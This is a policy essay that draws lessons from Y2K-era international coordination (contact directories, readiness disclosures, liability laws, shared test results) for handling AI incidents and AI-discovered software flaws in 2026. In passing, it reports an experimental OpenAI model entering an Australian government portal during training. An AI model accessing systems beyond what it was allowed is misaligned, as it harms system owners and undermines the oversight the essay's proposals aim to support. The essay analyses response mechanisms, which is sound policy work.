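The directory would be the easiest part of this effort to copy for AI. It needs no treaty, and governments can exchange telephone numbers before they agree on what an AI incident is. It would also have saved most of the nine days that OpenAI's notice to Australia took to get from a public inbox to the officials responsible for national cyber security.

A directory would have helped, but it would not have shortened the much longer wait before OpenAI sent the email, unless the company spent part of that time working out whom to tell.

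The 1998 directory could simply list names, because the coordinators had to stay in post for little more than a year. An AI directory should list offices, because individuals will move on, and those offices should have staff on duty at all hours. Each office would also need the authority to pass warnings to state or provincial bodies, since AI agents may enter their systems as readily as federal ones.

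A similar network for AI incidents would have to include developers as well as governments. A contact point in the American government would not have OpenAI's logs. If officials in another country noticed something odd on their servers and suspected an AI agent, they would want to phone the company that ran it fairly soon.

Listing both sides would also help officials detect impostors. The UN could put its Y2K list on a public website without much worry, because nobody stood to gain by sending a false warning about a date. In an AI incident, someone posing as a developer could trick a government into damaging itself by sending a convincing message that an agent had stolen passwords and a system must be shut down at once. An official who received such a message could call the developer back on the number in the directory before acting.

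Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that developers expand their emergency channels with national government representatives. This would help governments that already have close relations with a developer, but it would not by itself get a warning to the other countries where an agent has been active. The developer could warn those countries directly, or its home government could pass the warning on. Going through the home government would let it check the facts first, but would add a step, and a government may hesitate to tell a rival about a weakness in the rival's systems. The practice of 1999 supports sending the warning directly, with a copy to the home government.

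Wilkinson and colleagues also want back-channels between decision-makers, modelled on the Moscow-Washington hotline set up after the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline lets two leaders explain themselves before either overreacts, whereas the Y2K directory let an official in Chile find the right person in Bulgaria. An AI incident that looked like a deliberate attack might call for a hotline, but a duty officer would be enough for something like the Australian portal.

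### A permanent home

Someone has to keep a directory up to date, and the IYCC is a poor model for this. Its short life probably made it easier to set up, because governments could lend good people and tolerate a vague legal status when they knew both were temporary. But AI incidents have no expected end date, and if the body maintaining the directory closed after a year as planned, the directory would gradually become outdated.

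*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes how live indicators of risk, without continuous funding and skilled staff, decay into periodic check-ins that provide no early warning. Lists of telephone numbers are likely to decay without upkeep too. A test call every few months would be a cheap way to find the numbers that no longer work.

Wilkinson and colleagues discuss two existing bodies that could take on the job. One is the UN's office for digital and emerging technologies, which they think could develop protocols for cross-border AI incidents. Unlike a treaty, these would not need states to reach a diplomatic agreement first. The other is the international network of AI safety and security institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. Its members already work together on benchmarks, evaluations and joint testing, and some have agreements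 with developers that give them access other institutions lack. But this work is research, and Wilkinson and colleagues say that governments would have to expand the institutes' mandates and fund the expansion before the institutes could respond to crises.

Having an institute is not enough if developers don't think to call it. Australia had one in September 2026, and OpenAI still wrote elsewhere.

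Wilkinson and colleagues would start with rapid-response teams among allied countries, drawing on groups whose members already share intelligence or trust one another, such as the Five Eyes, the EU, the G7 and ASEAN. This is reasonable for the teams, because their members would see unrepaired flaws and perhaps a developer's logs, which few governments would show to everyone. A directory reveals much less. The Y2K list included Cuba and Libya, and an AI agent looking for statistics will not limit itself to allies' websites. It would therefore be better for a UN office to keep a directory open to every country and for the institutes to give technical help to countries that trust them.

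Mengesha proposes more than a list of contacts. A public authority would keep a registry of scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan for what they would do if a scenario occurred, including the trigger, the action and the resources behind it. The authority would look for gaps and overlaps between the plans. Without this planning, Mengesha warns, people will have the critical conversations for the first time during the crisis.

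Part of this resembles what the Y2K coordinators did at their conferences, where they compared contingency plans months ahead. Mengesha also thinks that transparency may be enough to improve coordination substantially without legal commitments, and the IYCC's record gives that some support. The proposed incentives have less in common with Y2K coordination. Companies might post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act when a trigger was met, or get easier access to public computing resources in return for good plans. A centre like the IYCC, with five staff and no formal powers, could collect plans but could not enforce the forfeiture of bonds.

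Blame would also make an AI network harder to run than the one in 1999. Wilkinson and colleagues count the COVID-19 pandemic as a failure of international coordination partly because governments could blame particular actors and so avoid admitting that they were all vulnerable. An AI incident usually involves a particular developer based in a particular country, so officials on a conference call about it may be thinking about lawsuits and sanctions as well as repairs. This is another reason to keep the directory modest and separate from any investigation, so that using it does not commit a government or a company to a view of who was at fault.

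The IYCC's approach of "pushing on any open door" would not work with AI developers. The IYCC could give up on an unresponsive institution because it had many others to try. Only a few companies build the most capable models, and none of them can answer on another's behalf. If one declines to reply, getting the facts would require a law that obliges it to answer.

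## Sharing readiness information before the date

A coordinator who telephoned a colleague abroad in 1999 mostly wanted to know whether that country's banks, power stations and airports would work in January. This readiness information had to come from the organisations that owned the systems, and it had to cover which systems could handle the year 2000, which could not yet, and what people would do if one failed. Most recipients could not check it themselves.

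Finance and aviation went furthest in sharing readiness information. Ahmad Kamal told reporters at the United Nations in June 1999 that these two sectors had received so much attention that shipping, health and other high-risk sectors had not received enough.

### The OECD's questionnaire

In 1998 ministers from the OECD's member countries told the organisation to raise awareness of Y2K and to report to a conference on electronic commerce in Ottawa that October. Its public management staff sent governments a questionnaire and received the answers in June and July. At the end of August the staff circulated a draft and gave governments until 7 September to comment, a deadline they admitted was tight. Governments were therefore largely checking information that their own officials had supplied.

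Governments answered more frankly than this arrangement might suggest. Even those with a reputation for leading the world on Y2K generally said they had done less than half the work on their own systems. Twelve countries provided results from their internal reviews, which showed mixed progress. Some others collected such results but kept them private. Nearly all the governments had a system for reporting on the public sector, but fewer also reviewed private companies.

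Denmark's accounting societies agreed to cover Y2K preparations in their annual reviews of companies, which would provide an outside opinion on those businesses. Accountants might not be able to judge a repaired program, but they could at least ask whether anyone had tested it.

The OECD recommended that governments and industries publish assessments regularly, because publication would push people to act. But reporting also takes time away from repairs, and the OECD warned that collecting the information was itself a burden.

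### Banks and their regulators

Four international committees of regulators, covering banking, payment systems, insurance and securities, set up the Joint Year 2000 Council in April 1998. The Bank for International Settlements in Basel, which serves central banks, ran the council's secretariat. The council was meant to share information among regulators and act as their point of contact with private initiatives (Joint Year 2000 Council, 1998).

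The main private initiative was the Global 2000 Co-ordinating Group, which grew to about 250 banks, securities firms and insurers. One source told The Independent that its founders had found they "were all asking the same types of questions". The group responded with a standard self-assessment form that combined numbers with written descriptions. James Devlin of Citigroup, the group's link to American banks, said in American Banker's *Y2K survey raises fears about poor countries* that "if we all fill out the same chart, we'll get consistency".

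In January 1999 the Joint Year 2000 Council (1999) complained that many countries still had too little information about individual firms. It strongly recommended forms like Global 2000's and told regulators to consider compulsory disclosure if firms would not share the information voluntarily. Some stock exchanges already required disclosure. The Australian exchange required a Y2K statement from every listed company, according to Peter Costello's *Year 2000 Preparedness in the Australian Financial Sector*, and the Johannesburg exchange threatened to delist companies that stayed silent, according to CIO's *International Intrigue*.

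Mandatory disclosure did more to produce statements than to make them informative. The US also had a disclosure rule for public corporations, but the Senate Special Committee found that companies were still reluctant to report poor progress.

Bank regulators could examine the firms they supervised as well as read their forms, but they used this power to varying degrees. The GAO (1999) found that regulators in France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom were assessing their institutions, but generally less extensively than American regulators. In Britain, Robin Guenier, who ran a firm of Y2K advisers, complained in The Independent that the Financial Services Authority took too much on trust. His business depended on people worrying about Y2K, but the GAO's finding is consistent with his complaint.

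Banks also depended on foreign telephone and power companies that no bank regulator supervised. The Joint Council offered these companies a website where they could post their status. Computerworld reported that Ernest Petrikis, then the council's chairman, had a rule for companies using the site. If an important utility had posted nothing, they should assume the utility might have problems and plan to work around them. This gave utilities a reason to post without a law requiring them to.

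Global 2000 had meanwhile researched how prepared whole countries were, and in 1999 it planned to post the results online to push lagging countries to catch up. So many countries did badly that it dropped the plan after a meeting in London. Regulators had begun to fear that lenders would pull their money out of the least prepared countries. Instead, the group gave its findings to the UN, officials in each country and its own steering committee.

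The fear was reasonable. The International Y2K Cooperation Center later reported that worries about emerging economies had briefly affected financial markets in the third quarter of 1999. But withholding the survey left other lenders without information about these countries that a few large banks on the steering committee had. Global 2000's public statements were reassuring but gave lenders very little to act on. Tech Monitor reported that Global 2000 rated the preparations of 96 per cent of nations as satisfactory, including France, while the British Foreign Office was still worried about small French businesses.

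### Airports and air traffic control

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, had an advantage in asking for readiness statements because its member states already had a duty to publish changes in the safety or reliability of their airports and navigation services. In 1998 its assembly urged them to publish the Y2K status of those services by 1 July 1999 (ICAO, 1998). They could do so through the same channels they used for notices about faulty radio beacons.

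The standard format for the published statements was late, however. ICAO had sent states a checklist and a questionnaire, but in March 1999, about fifteen weeks before the deadline, officials from 39 countries meeting in Paris still had to ask it for the format "as a matter of urgency". ICAO's *Status of Y2K Preparations and Contingency Planning in the European Region* (1999) records the request.

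The airlines' association, IATA, ran its own survey of 1,800 airports and air traffic control networks. Its staff also visited more than 100 providers of air traffic systems and said they had covered 123 states, according to FlightGlobal. This was much more checking than the OECD had attempted, and the effort was worthwhile to airlines because they needed the answers.

IATA and ICAO first planned to "enforce" compliance by publishing their assessments, FlightGlobal reported. They instead promised confidentiality, so that states would report problems and get help with them. According to Flight International, states could consult ICAO's database and airlines could consult IATA's, but passengers could see neither. IATA's director-general, Pierre Jeanniot, said in Freight News' *Governments will be alerted in dire cases* that the airlines would decide whether to fly on 1 January, which would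 mean the information had gone to the people who had to act on it.

Some countries did not report their readiness even when promised confidentiality. In September 1999, more than two months after the deadline, the inspector general of the US Transportation Department told a hearing that 53 countries had not answered ICAO's survey. He said the US had not decided whether to let its airlines fly to them, according to Nextgov's *Y2K bug still poses risk to air travel* (1999). Flight International counted 156 reports from ICAO's 185 members. Some of the countries that had not reported, such as San Marino, hardly mattered to air traffic, but industry sources said Russia was also among them.

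Warwick wrote that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relied on ICAO to ensure that other countries were compliant, and that the State Department would use these reports to advise airlines on each country. For firmer assurance on the most important routes, the FAA hoped to test its systems jointly with six countries that accounted for 60 per cent of flights into and out of the United States.

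Aviation Week's *ICAO President Reports A "Very High Level" of Y2K readiness Among Members* reported that by 20 December, states with 99.5 per cent of international traffic had told ICAO that their air traffic control was ready or would be by the end of the month. Planners also prepared for failures. According to ICAO, most of the contingency plans aimed to keep the main international routes open even if a major facility shut down.

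### Two laws to protect people who disclosed

According to the Senate Special Committee, companies that said little about their readiness most often cited fear of litigation and fear of losing competitive advantage. Suppose a manufacturer wrote to a hospital that its pumps had passed their tests, and one then failed. The hospital could use the letter against the manufacturer in court. But if the manufacturer admitted that it hadn't finished testing, the hospital might buy from another company, so a cautious lawyer would advise the manufacturer to write nothing.

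The US Congress, in the *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* (1998), found that worry about liability was holding back the exchange of information. The Act became law on 19 October 1998. It created no duty to disclose, but changed what could happen to someone who did:

- A company could label a written statement about its own systems or products a "year 2000 readiness disclosure". An opponent in a civil case could not then generally use it against the company to prove that what it said was true. A court could lift this protection for bad faith or fraud.
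- Someone suing over a false Y2K statement, labelled or not, had to show that it was material and that the speaker knew it was false, meant to deceive or was reckless about its accuracy. An honest mistake was not enough. The proof had to be "clear and convincing", a higher standard than the usual one in civil cases.
- A federal agency could make a special request for Y2K data. Without the provider's consent it could not pass the answers to a third party or release them under freedom of information law, and nobody could use them in a civil action.
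- Competitors could work together to correct or avoid Y2K failures, and could share information for that purpose, without breaking antitrust law. This exemption ran until 14 July 2001. It did not cover agreements to boycott anyone, divide a market, or fix prices or output, and Congress told courts to read it narrowly.

Regulators kept their powers to demand information and bring cases. A customer could still sue over a failed product, as long as the claim did not rest only on a Y2K statement.

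Australia followed four months later with the *Year 2000 Information Disclosure Act 1999*, which offered simpler protection. If a written statement dealt only with Y2K matters, named the person who had authorised it and carried a notice that the Act applied, nobody could bring a civil action over it or use it in evidence against the person who made it. The Act did not protect knowing or reckless falsehoods, statements made to a particular customer in forming a contract, or statements made mainly to sell something to consumers. To rely on the Act, a company also had to explain to its opponent in writing why it believed the statement was not knowingly or recklessly false. The Act exempted arrangements for disclosing Y2K information from the main ban on anti-competitive agreements.

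Under one exception in the Australian Act, a statement lost its protection if a contract or a law had obliged the company to make it. If Australia now requires AI developers to report, reusing the 1999 wording would not protect those reports.

Neither law reduced a company's liability for selling faulty software. Computerworld warned Australian readers that their Act did nothing to reduce the likelihood of lawsuits over the failures themselves. It is also hard to tell how much more companies disclosed because of the laws. After the American Act passed, the Senate committee still described disclosure as "bare-bones" and complained that companies had not cooperated. The laws addressed companies' fear of being sued over what they disclosed, but not their fear that disclosure would hurt sales.

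### Were the self-reports accurate?

The IYCC concluded in its final report that national coordinators had "almost invariably" predicted the outcome better than outside organisations. It explained that coordinators leaned towards caution because they knew that people would hold them to their words on 1 January, and that a public they had misled would be harder to manage than one they had warned. Outsiders, it said, assumed the coordinators were boasting and discounted their claims.

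Some of the outsiders were certainly too pessimistic. *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse* quotes Maggie Parent, who represented Morgan Stanley Dean Witter in Global 2000: "We expected there to be some significant blowouts." Some governments also reported unfavorably on their own progress, telling the OECD in 1998 that they had done less than half the work.

But according to the same article, Paraguay's own coordinator, who was as close to the problem as anyone, had predicted heavy disruption. The IYCC's predictions were also mixed. In December 1999 it correctly expected most critical systems to work about as well as usual, but it also expected "degraded performance" in services such as electricity, according to Scoop's *Y2K Will Have Only 'Moderate' Impact*.

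The larger difficulty is that almost everything went well almost everywhere. A coordinator who said the lights would stay on would have been right whether they had tested every power station or none. Separating knowledge from luck would require cases of countries that declared themselves ready and then failed, and there were hardly any. The evidence about outcomes was also largely self-reported. Willemssen (2000) cautioned in *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* that countries had supplied the IYCC's rollover data themselves and that American companies were probably not reporting minor faults.

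The IYCC was also judging its own partners. The national coordinators could comment on the final draft, and several of them sat on the steering committee that approved its publication. These problems don't make the finding false, but they do mean that the evidence that outsiders were too pessimistic is much better than the evidence that coordinators were especially accurate.

The IYCC's best example comes from a company rather than a coordinator. Some people feared that Russia's gas supplies would fail in midwinter, and Gasum, the Finnish company that imported the gas, publicly and correctly dismissed the worry. Gasum wrote in its 1999 annual report that Finland's natural gas came from Western Siberia and was supplied by the Russian company Gazprom and its subsidiaries. Gas met 11 per cent of the country's primary energy needs. Gasum would have been among the first to suffer if Gazprom had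 failed, so it had a strong reason to find out the truth, and it dealt with Gazprom all the time. It also had customers to reassure, which was a reason to play down the risk, but a buyer with no alternative supplier is still a better source than either the seller or a distant analyst.

The IYCC also found that detailed information calmed the public where bland assurances did not. It offered no measurements of public confidence, but the claim is plausible. Nichols (1999) reported that when analysts named Germany among the least prepared countries in November 1999, the German air traffic authority replied that navigation and safety systems would work normally but that plumbing, lighting and even telecommunications might be a problem. Officials are easier to believe about critical systems when they admit that lesser ones may fail. Global 2000's withheld survey suggests that detail can also alarm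 people, because a detailed list of the least prepared countries might well have started the panic it was meant to prevent. Detail seems to calm people when it comes with a plan for handling failures.

The IYCC's third finding, that published information lagged the facts by weeks or months, is the best supported. The governments' answers to the OECD were two to four months old when ministers met in Ottawa. In September 1999, within a day of the hearing, the FAA produced newer data showing that 35 countries had not answered ICAO, down from 53. Most countries were making progress, so old data made them look less prepared than they were, which probably explains some of the outsiders' pessimism.

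### AI safety frameworks

The nearest equivalent for AI is the safety framework, a document in which a developer lists the dangerous abilities it tests its models for and the precautions it will take if it finds them. As with a Y2K statement, the organisation with most of the facts issues it before any harm occurs.

But an AI developer can never say that it is ready. A payroll program that passed its tests in June 1999 would pass them again in December if nobody had altered it, and the Joint Year 2000 Council urged banks to change their repaired systems as little as possible. AI developers replace their models often, and a model may behave differently when given new tools. An accurate statement about OpenAI's public products would have given Australia no information about the experimental model that entered the Services Australia portal.

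AI also has no fixed date, like 1 January 2000, that will test whether precautions were adequate. If the IYCC was right, national coordinators were honest because everyone would soon know whether they had been. A developer that overstates its precautions may not be tested for years, or may be tested by an incident visible only in its own logs. Governments would therefore be unwise to give developers the trust that the IYCC recommended for national coordinators.

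Rivalry is a further obstacle. Banks wanted one another to be ready because a bank that couldn't pay would hurt those it owed. AI developers depend on one another much less. A developer that publishes an embarrassing test result may lose customers to a competitor that ran the same test and kept quiet, or never ran it. Companies were already keeping quiet for competitive reasons in 1999, even though they all shared the same problem and it would soon be over.

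The methods would transfer better. A shared form could require each developer to name the model version, say who tested it and when, list what nobody has tested, and describe how staff would stop the model. The test date matters most, since the Y2K figures went out of date so quickly. Governments and large customers could also apply Petrikis's rule and treat a blank entry as a warning. That would put some pressure on developers, although a customer with few suppliers to choose from has limited leverage.

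Someone outside the company would have to check at least part of the form. IATA's visits and the FAA's joint tests with its six most important partners are good models, because neither tried to check everything. A witness like Gasum is harder to find. Companies that build products on a developer's model depend on it and see how it behaves in use, but they don't see its training runs, which is where the Australian intrusion began. Government testing institutes with early access to models may be the closest equivalent.

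Some results would have to stay confidential, and the tiered access that aviation used would suit them. But the American rule on special data requests would need to change first, because it barred agencies from giving the answers to any third party without consent. Third parties would presumably include a foreign government whose systems were at risk.

### The antitrust dispute of 2026

A developer doesn't need an antitrust exemption to publish its own framework, but it may want one before privately comparing test results with competitors. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's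 chief executive, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

The 1998 exemption is a useful precedent for Amodei's request but a poor defence against the subscribers' claim. An exemption on the same terms would let developers tell one another about a dangerous behaviour and how to correct it. But Congress excluded agreements to fix output, and a court might well treat a promise to release models later, or to train fewer of them, as such an agreement. The question hardly arose in 1998, because companies that repaired their software together were not reducing what they supplied to customers.

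The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reported in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would be quicker and might reassure companies that only want to exchange warnings. But it would not stop private plaintiffs, such as the chatbot subscribers, from suing, and in 1998 Congress blamed the silence on worry about lawsuits as much as on the law itself. A statute limited to test results and warnings would address that worry more reliably. Congress could give it an expiry date, as it did in 1998, but would have to choose the date without knowing when the problem would end. Other countries would also have to pass their own versions, as Australia did in 1999, before developers could share information across borders with the same confidence.

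## Sharing fixes and test results

In 1996, estimates for preparing mainframe business software for the year 2000 ran from $1 to $2 per line of code, according to the International Y2K Cooperation Center. A company with a 500,000-line accounting program could therefore expect to pay between $500,000 and $1 million. Forecasters expected a shortage of programmers to push the price above $4 per line by 1998, which would have raised the bill to more than $2 million. Instead, the price fell to "a few pennies per line". At three cents per line, the same program would have cost $15,000 to prepare.

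Some budgets shrank, but the US government's grew. It expected to spend less than $3 billion on its own systems and spent $8.5 billion, because agencies kept finding that the work took longer than they had estimated, as John Koskinen told the Office of International Information Programs. The agencies had begun coordinated work in 1995, years before the best tools existed. Countries and companies that started late gained the most from the fall in price.

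### Tools, shortcuts and templates

The IYCC attributed the fall in price to automated tools that had become very accurate and efficient at repairing code. Powerful code-checking tools, which nobody had in 1998, greatly sped up repairs and testing in the final year.

Programmers also learned simpler ways to make the repair. Koskinen said the expected shortage of programmers didn't happen partly because of "windowing", which keeps the two-digit year and adds a rule for working out the century. If the rule puts the dividing line at 30, the program reads 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999, and 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029. It then correctly calculates that a man born in 1960 turns 40 in 2000, and programmers don't have to widen every date field in the system.

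A date window eventually runs out. Two systems may also use different cutoff years, so that one reads "40" as 1940 and the other as 2040. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) warned of both problems.

Governments could copy one another's management methods as well as their code. The Senate Special Committee reported in 1999 that the World Bank offered a tool kit for running a Y2K programme, along with grants for planning and carrying it out. The IYCC believed that advice on setting up a national Y2K office, managing repairs and rehearsing contingency plans cut months off the schedule in many countries. That is plausible, but the tools were improving over the same period, so the two effects would be hard to separate.

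### What late starters could skip

Koskinen's favourite example was lifts. When he took the job, people assumed that lifts with date-sensitive chips might stop. About a year of testing showed that they had no problem, so a country that started later could leave its lifts alone. In mid-1999 the American chemical manufacturers' association and the Environmental Protection Agency published a brochure that listed the systems at risk in a chemical plant and explained how to repair them. A plant with none of the listed systems was probably in good shape.

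The IYCC called this "leapfrogging". It saved the most work on embedded chips, where early testers had to look nearly everywhere. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2 to 3 per cent of chips to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, analysis of test results had cut the forecast to 0.001 per cent, according to the Senate Special Committee. For the 25 billion chips in the OECD's estimate, that is a drop from at least 500 million expected failures to about 250,000.

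Electricity companies shared test results through their research institute, EPRI, which began a programme on embedded chips in the autumn of 1997. According to the EPRI Journal (1999), members contributed lists of their equipment, test procedures and results to a shared database. EPRI's staff entered much of the data themselves to keep descriptions of the same device consistent and easy to search. Members could also send people to watch one another's tests.

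Sharing test results saved a lot of work because the tests were awkward to run. Engineers usually had to wait until a plant was down for maintenance or refuelling, set the clock to 31 December 1999 and let the device run into the new year, then repeat the test for several other risky dates. A large control system could contain 60 or 70 clocks, some of which did not appear on any screen. Many companies owned the same products. Power stations and oil refineries used the same Honeywell control system, for example, so a utility's results could be useful to Texaco. Engineers also learned that many devices were "date dumb", meaning that the date did not affect how they worked.

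Somebody had to go first, however. The early starters were mostly those who depended heavily on computers and could not afford to wait. Koskinen thought the major banks would never have finished if everyone had put off the work until early 1999. Some of the speed of the late starters was also borrowed time, because many simply set their clocks back to an earlier year, which kept a system running but left the fault in place. (Critics later pointed to the late starters' good results as evidence that others had wasted money.)

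### Open lists and closed ones

In September 1998 the computer services company Electronic Data Systems (EDS) put its database of Y2K information on the web for free. It covered more than 129,000 products from over 3,400 suppliers, according to Nextgov's *EDS sets precedent for Y2K info sharing* (1998). EDS also tracked product lines sold from one supplier to another, so that customers could find out which company now owned the line a product came from. The database's manager called it "a drop in the bucket" compared with all the products on the market. Koskinen welcomed it but expected most companies to hold back until Congress gave them legal protection, which it did the following month.

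The IYCC found that almost every body that coordinated or assessed Y2K work built a detailed database, but that most private organisations did not share the details with outsiders, for reasons of liability, security or commercial advantage. It judged that closed data on individual devices, such as test results for medical equipment, helped the people who had access to focus their work, but that closed data on whole organisations, such as airports' readiness plans, was usually no better than public data and sometimes less accurate.

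The IYCC didn't explain the difference, but the likely reason is that a test result for one model of infusion pump applies to every unaltered pump of that model, and will still apply in six months, whereas an airport's readiness changes from week to week. A confidential account of that readiness may also come from the same officials who wrote the public one.

Even an open list could be hard to use. On the GAO's recommendation, US agencies set up a public clearinghouse for medical equipment. The FDA's *Help for the Biomedical Equipment Y2K Status Database Search* (1999) explained that manufacturers could declare that none of their products used dates, list which products were compliant or had problems, or just give their website address. By June 1999, 427 manufacturers had given a web address. GAO staff went through those sites and counted about 4,445 non-compliant products, which brought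 the total to almost five times what people had believed, according to Relias Media's *Multiply number of noncompliant items by 5*. Relias Media's *Y2K concerns remain despite assurances* reported that surveys suggested few health care providers had heard of the clearinghouse.

The manufacturers could also be wrong. The International Y2K Cooperation Center's *IY2KCC Summary Report on Y2K Glitches Experienced Worldwide* (2000) describes a hospital in Sri Lanka whose supplier had certified that its only 24-hour heart monitor was ready for 2000. At the rollover the monitor's date jumped to 1994, and the hospital could no longer use the part that analysed the recordings. A test result from another hospital with the same model would have been more useful than the certificate.

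### The card software that merchants did not upgrade

CyberCash, an American company, made software that shops used to process card payments. Older versions could not handle the year 2000 and might post the same charge more than once. The company offered a free upgrade in 1999, but some merchants still had not installed it in January 2000.

The harm from double billing was small. Computerworld's *Merchants without Y2K fix may double bill* reports that Visa normally saw about 3,000 double billings among 100 million transactions a day, and that Visa's spokesman said the number had roughly doubled. Card companies were already looking for duplicates, so they could correct many of them.

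The card industry blamed the merchants. Some probably did ignore the upgrade, but others had never heard of it. CyberCash announced it with a notice on its website and postcards to registered users, but many shops had bought the software from a reseller. Rudy Socha, who ran an online shop in Ohio, told Computerworld that neither CyberCash nor his reseller had warned him, and that the reseller claimed to have received no notice either. When Socha did get the fix, it didn't work. ClickZ's *The Y2K Bug Was in the Channel*, an opinion column that put the number of affected stores at about 6,000, argued that CyberCash could not follow up because it did not know who its final customers were.

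This was about as easy as a repair could be, because the maker knew the fault, provided the fix for free and had a year to tell people in one country and one language.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The closest parallel to Y2K repair is the repair of software flaws that AI finds. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting such flaws that the company did not release it to the public. Mogull (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos is Here*, summarised the company's tests for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. The model found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser it worked on, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. In a test on part of the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced a working attack 181 times, whereas an earlier Claude model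 had done so twice in several hundred attempts.

The model found a number of flaws in Linux, but after several thousand scans it could not exploit any of them remotely, because Linux has layers of defence behind each piece of code. The research group Epoch AI concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model's improvement at exploiting flaws was real, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

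Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to selected companies and to maintainers of open-source software (code that anyone may use and alter) so that they could repair their products before others had a comparable model. *Y2K 2.0* (Dash, 2026) names three American companies, Google, Microsoft and Apple, that were trying out Anthropic's tools. Anthropic, a private company, decided who could take part, and neither Dash nor Mogull describes any procedure by which a foreign government could ask to join. Other countries would still benefit, because they use the same phones and operating systems and would receive the repairs. But a country that relied on software from a small local supplier might receive none.

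Dash thought it was lucky that a relatively careful company had got there first, and he expected its rivals to "play favorites" about who could protect themselves. The head start was also short, because on 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

### Hurried repairs in November

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency had outages, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the country. *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) said that most of these malfunctions appeared to come from efforts to secure systems against future attacks. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is AI Breaking the Internet?* also pointed to organisations rushing to patch flaws that AI had found.

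The Associated Press was more cautious in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026). The government and the companies said they had no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages, and Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage. The link to AI is therefore indirect. It is strongest for the NSA, because the director of national intelligence attributed the agency's outage to this kind of patching.

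Repairs also caused problems in 1999. In Manatee County, Florida, 20,000 customers got their water bills a month late after changes meant to fix Y2K, and the telephone company Ameritech had to reprint part of the Milwaukee directory because its updated software had filled the government listings with errors. The usual precaution was to finish early, test thoroughly and then leave the system alone. An organisation with a flaw that attackers may already know about has very little time for this, so it has to choose between installing a barely tested repair and staying exposed while it tests.

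Shared test results could make this choice easier. If an airline found that a repair crashed its booking system, other airlines with the same system would want to know within the hour. Once the repair is public, a record of what it breaks is of little use to attackers. A database like EPRI's, open to operators in any country, would probably be more useful now than it was in 1999. More than 50 leaders in government and industry told VandeHei and Allen that frequent outages in 2027 were the best they could hope for.

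### The comparison with Y2K

Mogull argues that this is a "Y2K-level moment". He thinks the world coped with Y2K because governments treated it as a system-wide problem with a hard deadline and committed national resources to it, and he wants them to do the same now. But he also thinks events will move too fast to wait for governments.

Mogull's main worry is what he calls the deployment gap. Fixing every major operating system tomorrow could still leave tens of thousands of organisations exposed, because they cannot install fixes quickly, cannot install them at all or don't know what software they run. CyberCash had a small version of this problem, so the resemblance to Y2K is fairly close on this point. Mogull's first piece of advice, to make an inventory, was also the first step in 1999.

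Dash calls the situation "Y2K 2.0" but says this time nobody knows which systems contain the fault or when the deadline is. He also says attackers are searching the same shared code with the same kinds of AI model.

The presence of attackers matters most for sharing, because it changes the effects of the methods used in 1999. Cheaper code-checking tools helped only the people making Y2K repairs, but cheaper ways to find flaws also help attackers. Leapfrogging, in which countries that started late used the experience of others, worked because waiting was safe until the date arrived. A country that waits now may be attacked before it can benefit from anyone else's experience. A public list of unrepaired flaws would help attackers as well as defenders, unlike a list of Y2K faults. Even a repair reveals information, because anyone can compare the old code with the new to see what changed.

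In *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (1999), the GAO told a Senate committee that protection against hostile attacks would have to be continuous, and that organisations would need to keep revising their inventories and priorities as the risks changed.

The open approach of the EDS database would not suit flaws that have no repair yet. The IYCC's finding about closed data is a better model, since detailed technical results proved useful to people who could act on them. A developer that finds a flaw should first tell the product's maker, wherever it is based, and then the operators of critical systems that use the product. The flaw should be listed publicly only when the repair is available. A list of organisations that have yet to install the repair should stay closed, and on the IYCC's evidence outsiders wouldn't lose much.

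### Warnings about encryption

Some flaws cannot be fixed quickly. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods meant to resist quantum computers. One contained a new attack, and the other three supported the security of some lattice systems, The Record reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). Anthropic said the results had no practical consequences for today's security systems, and a panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found that the attack does not break the US standards. The Council on Foreign Relations overstated the results when it wrote that the company had "broken" lattice cryptography.

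Other discoveries, about encryption now in use, remained unpublished. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that they were separate from Anthropic's papers, according to a second report in The Record, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). US officials urged a faster switch to newer methods because of these discoveries, but saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Anthropic and OpenAI had told the US government about weaknesses they had found. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to these findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

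This is a way to share the fix without revealing the flaw. It works here because the newer encryption already exists, so a bank can start switching without knowing what is wrong with the old kind. But foreign governments have to take the warning largely on trust, and one that distrusts Washington may wait. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who favours careful disclosure, points out that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

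### Faults inside a hosted model

When the fault is in an AI model, the owner of the affected computers may have nothing to repair. Mogull explains that the most capable models run on their developers' infrastructure and that customers reach them over the internet. A foreign government can restrict or block a model, as Indonesia did with Grok, but only the developer can change how it behaves.

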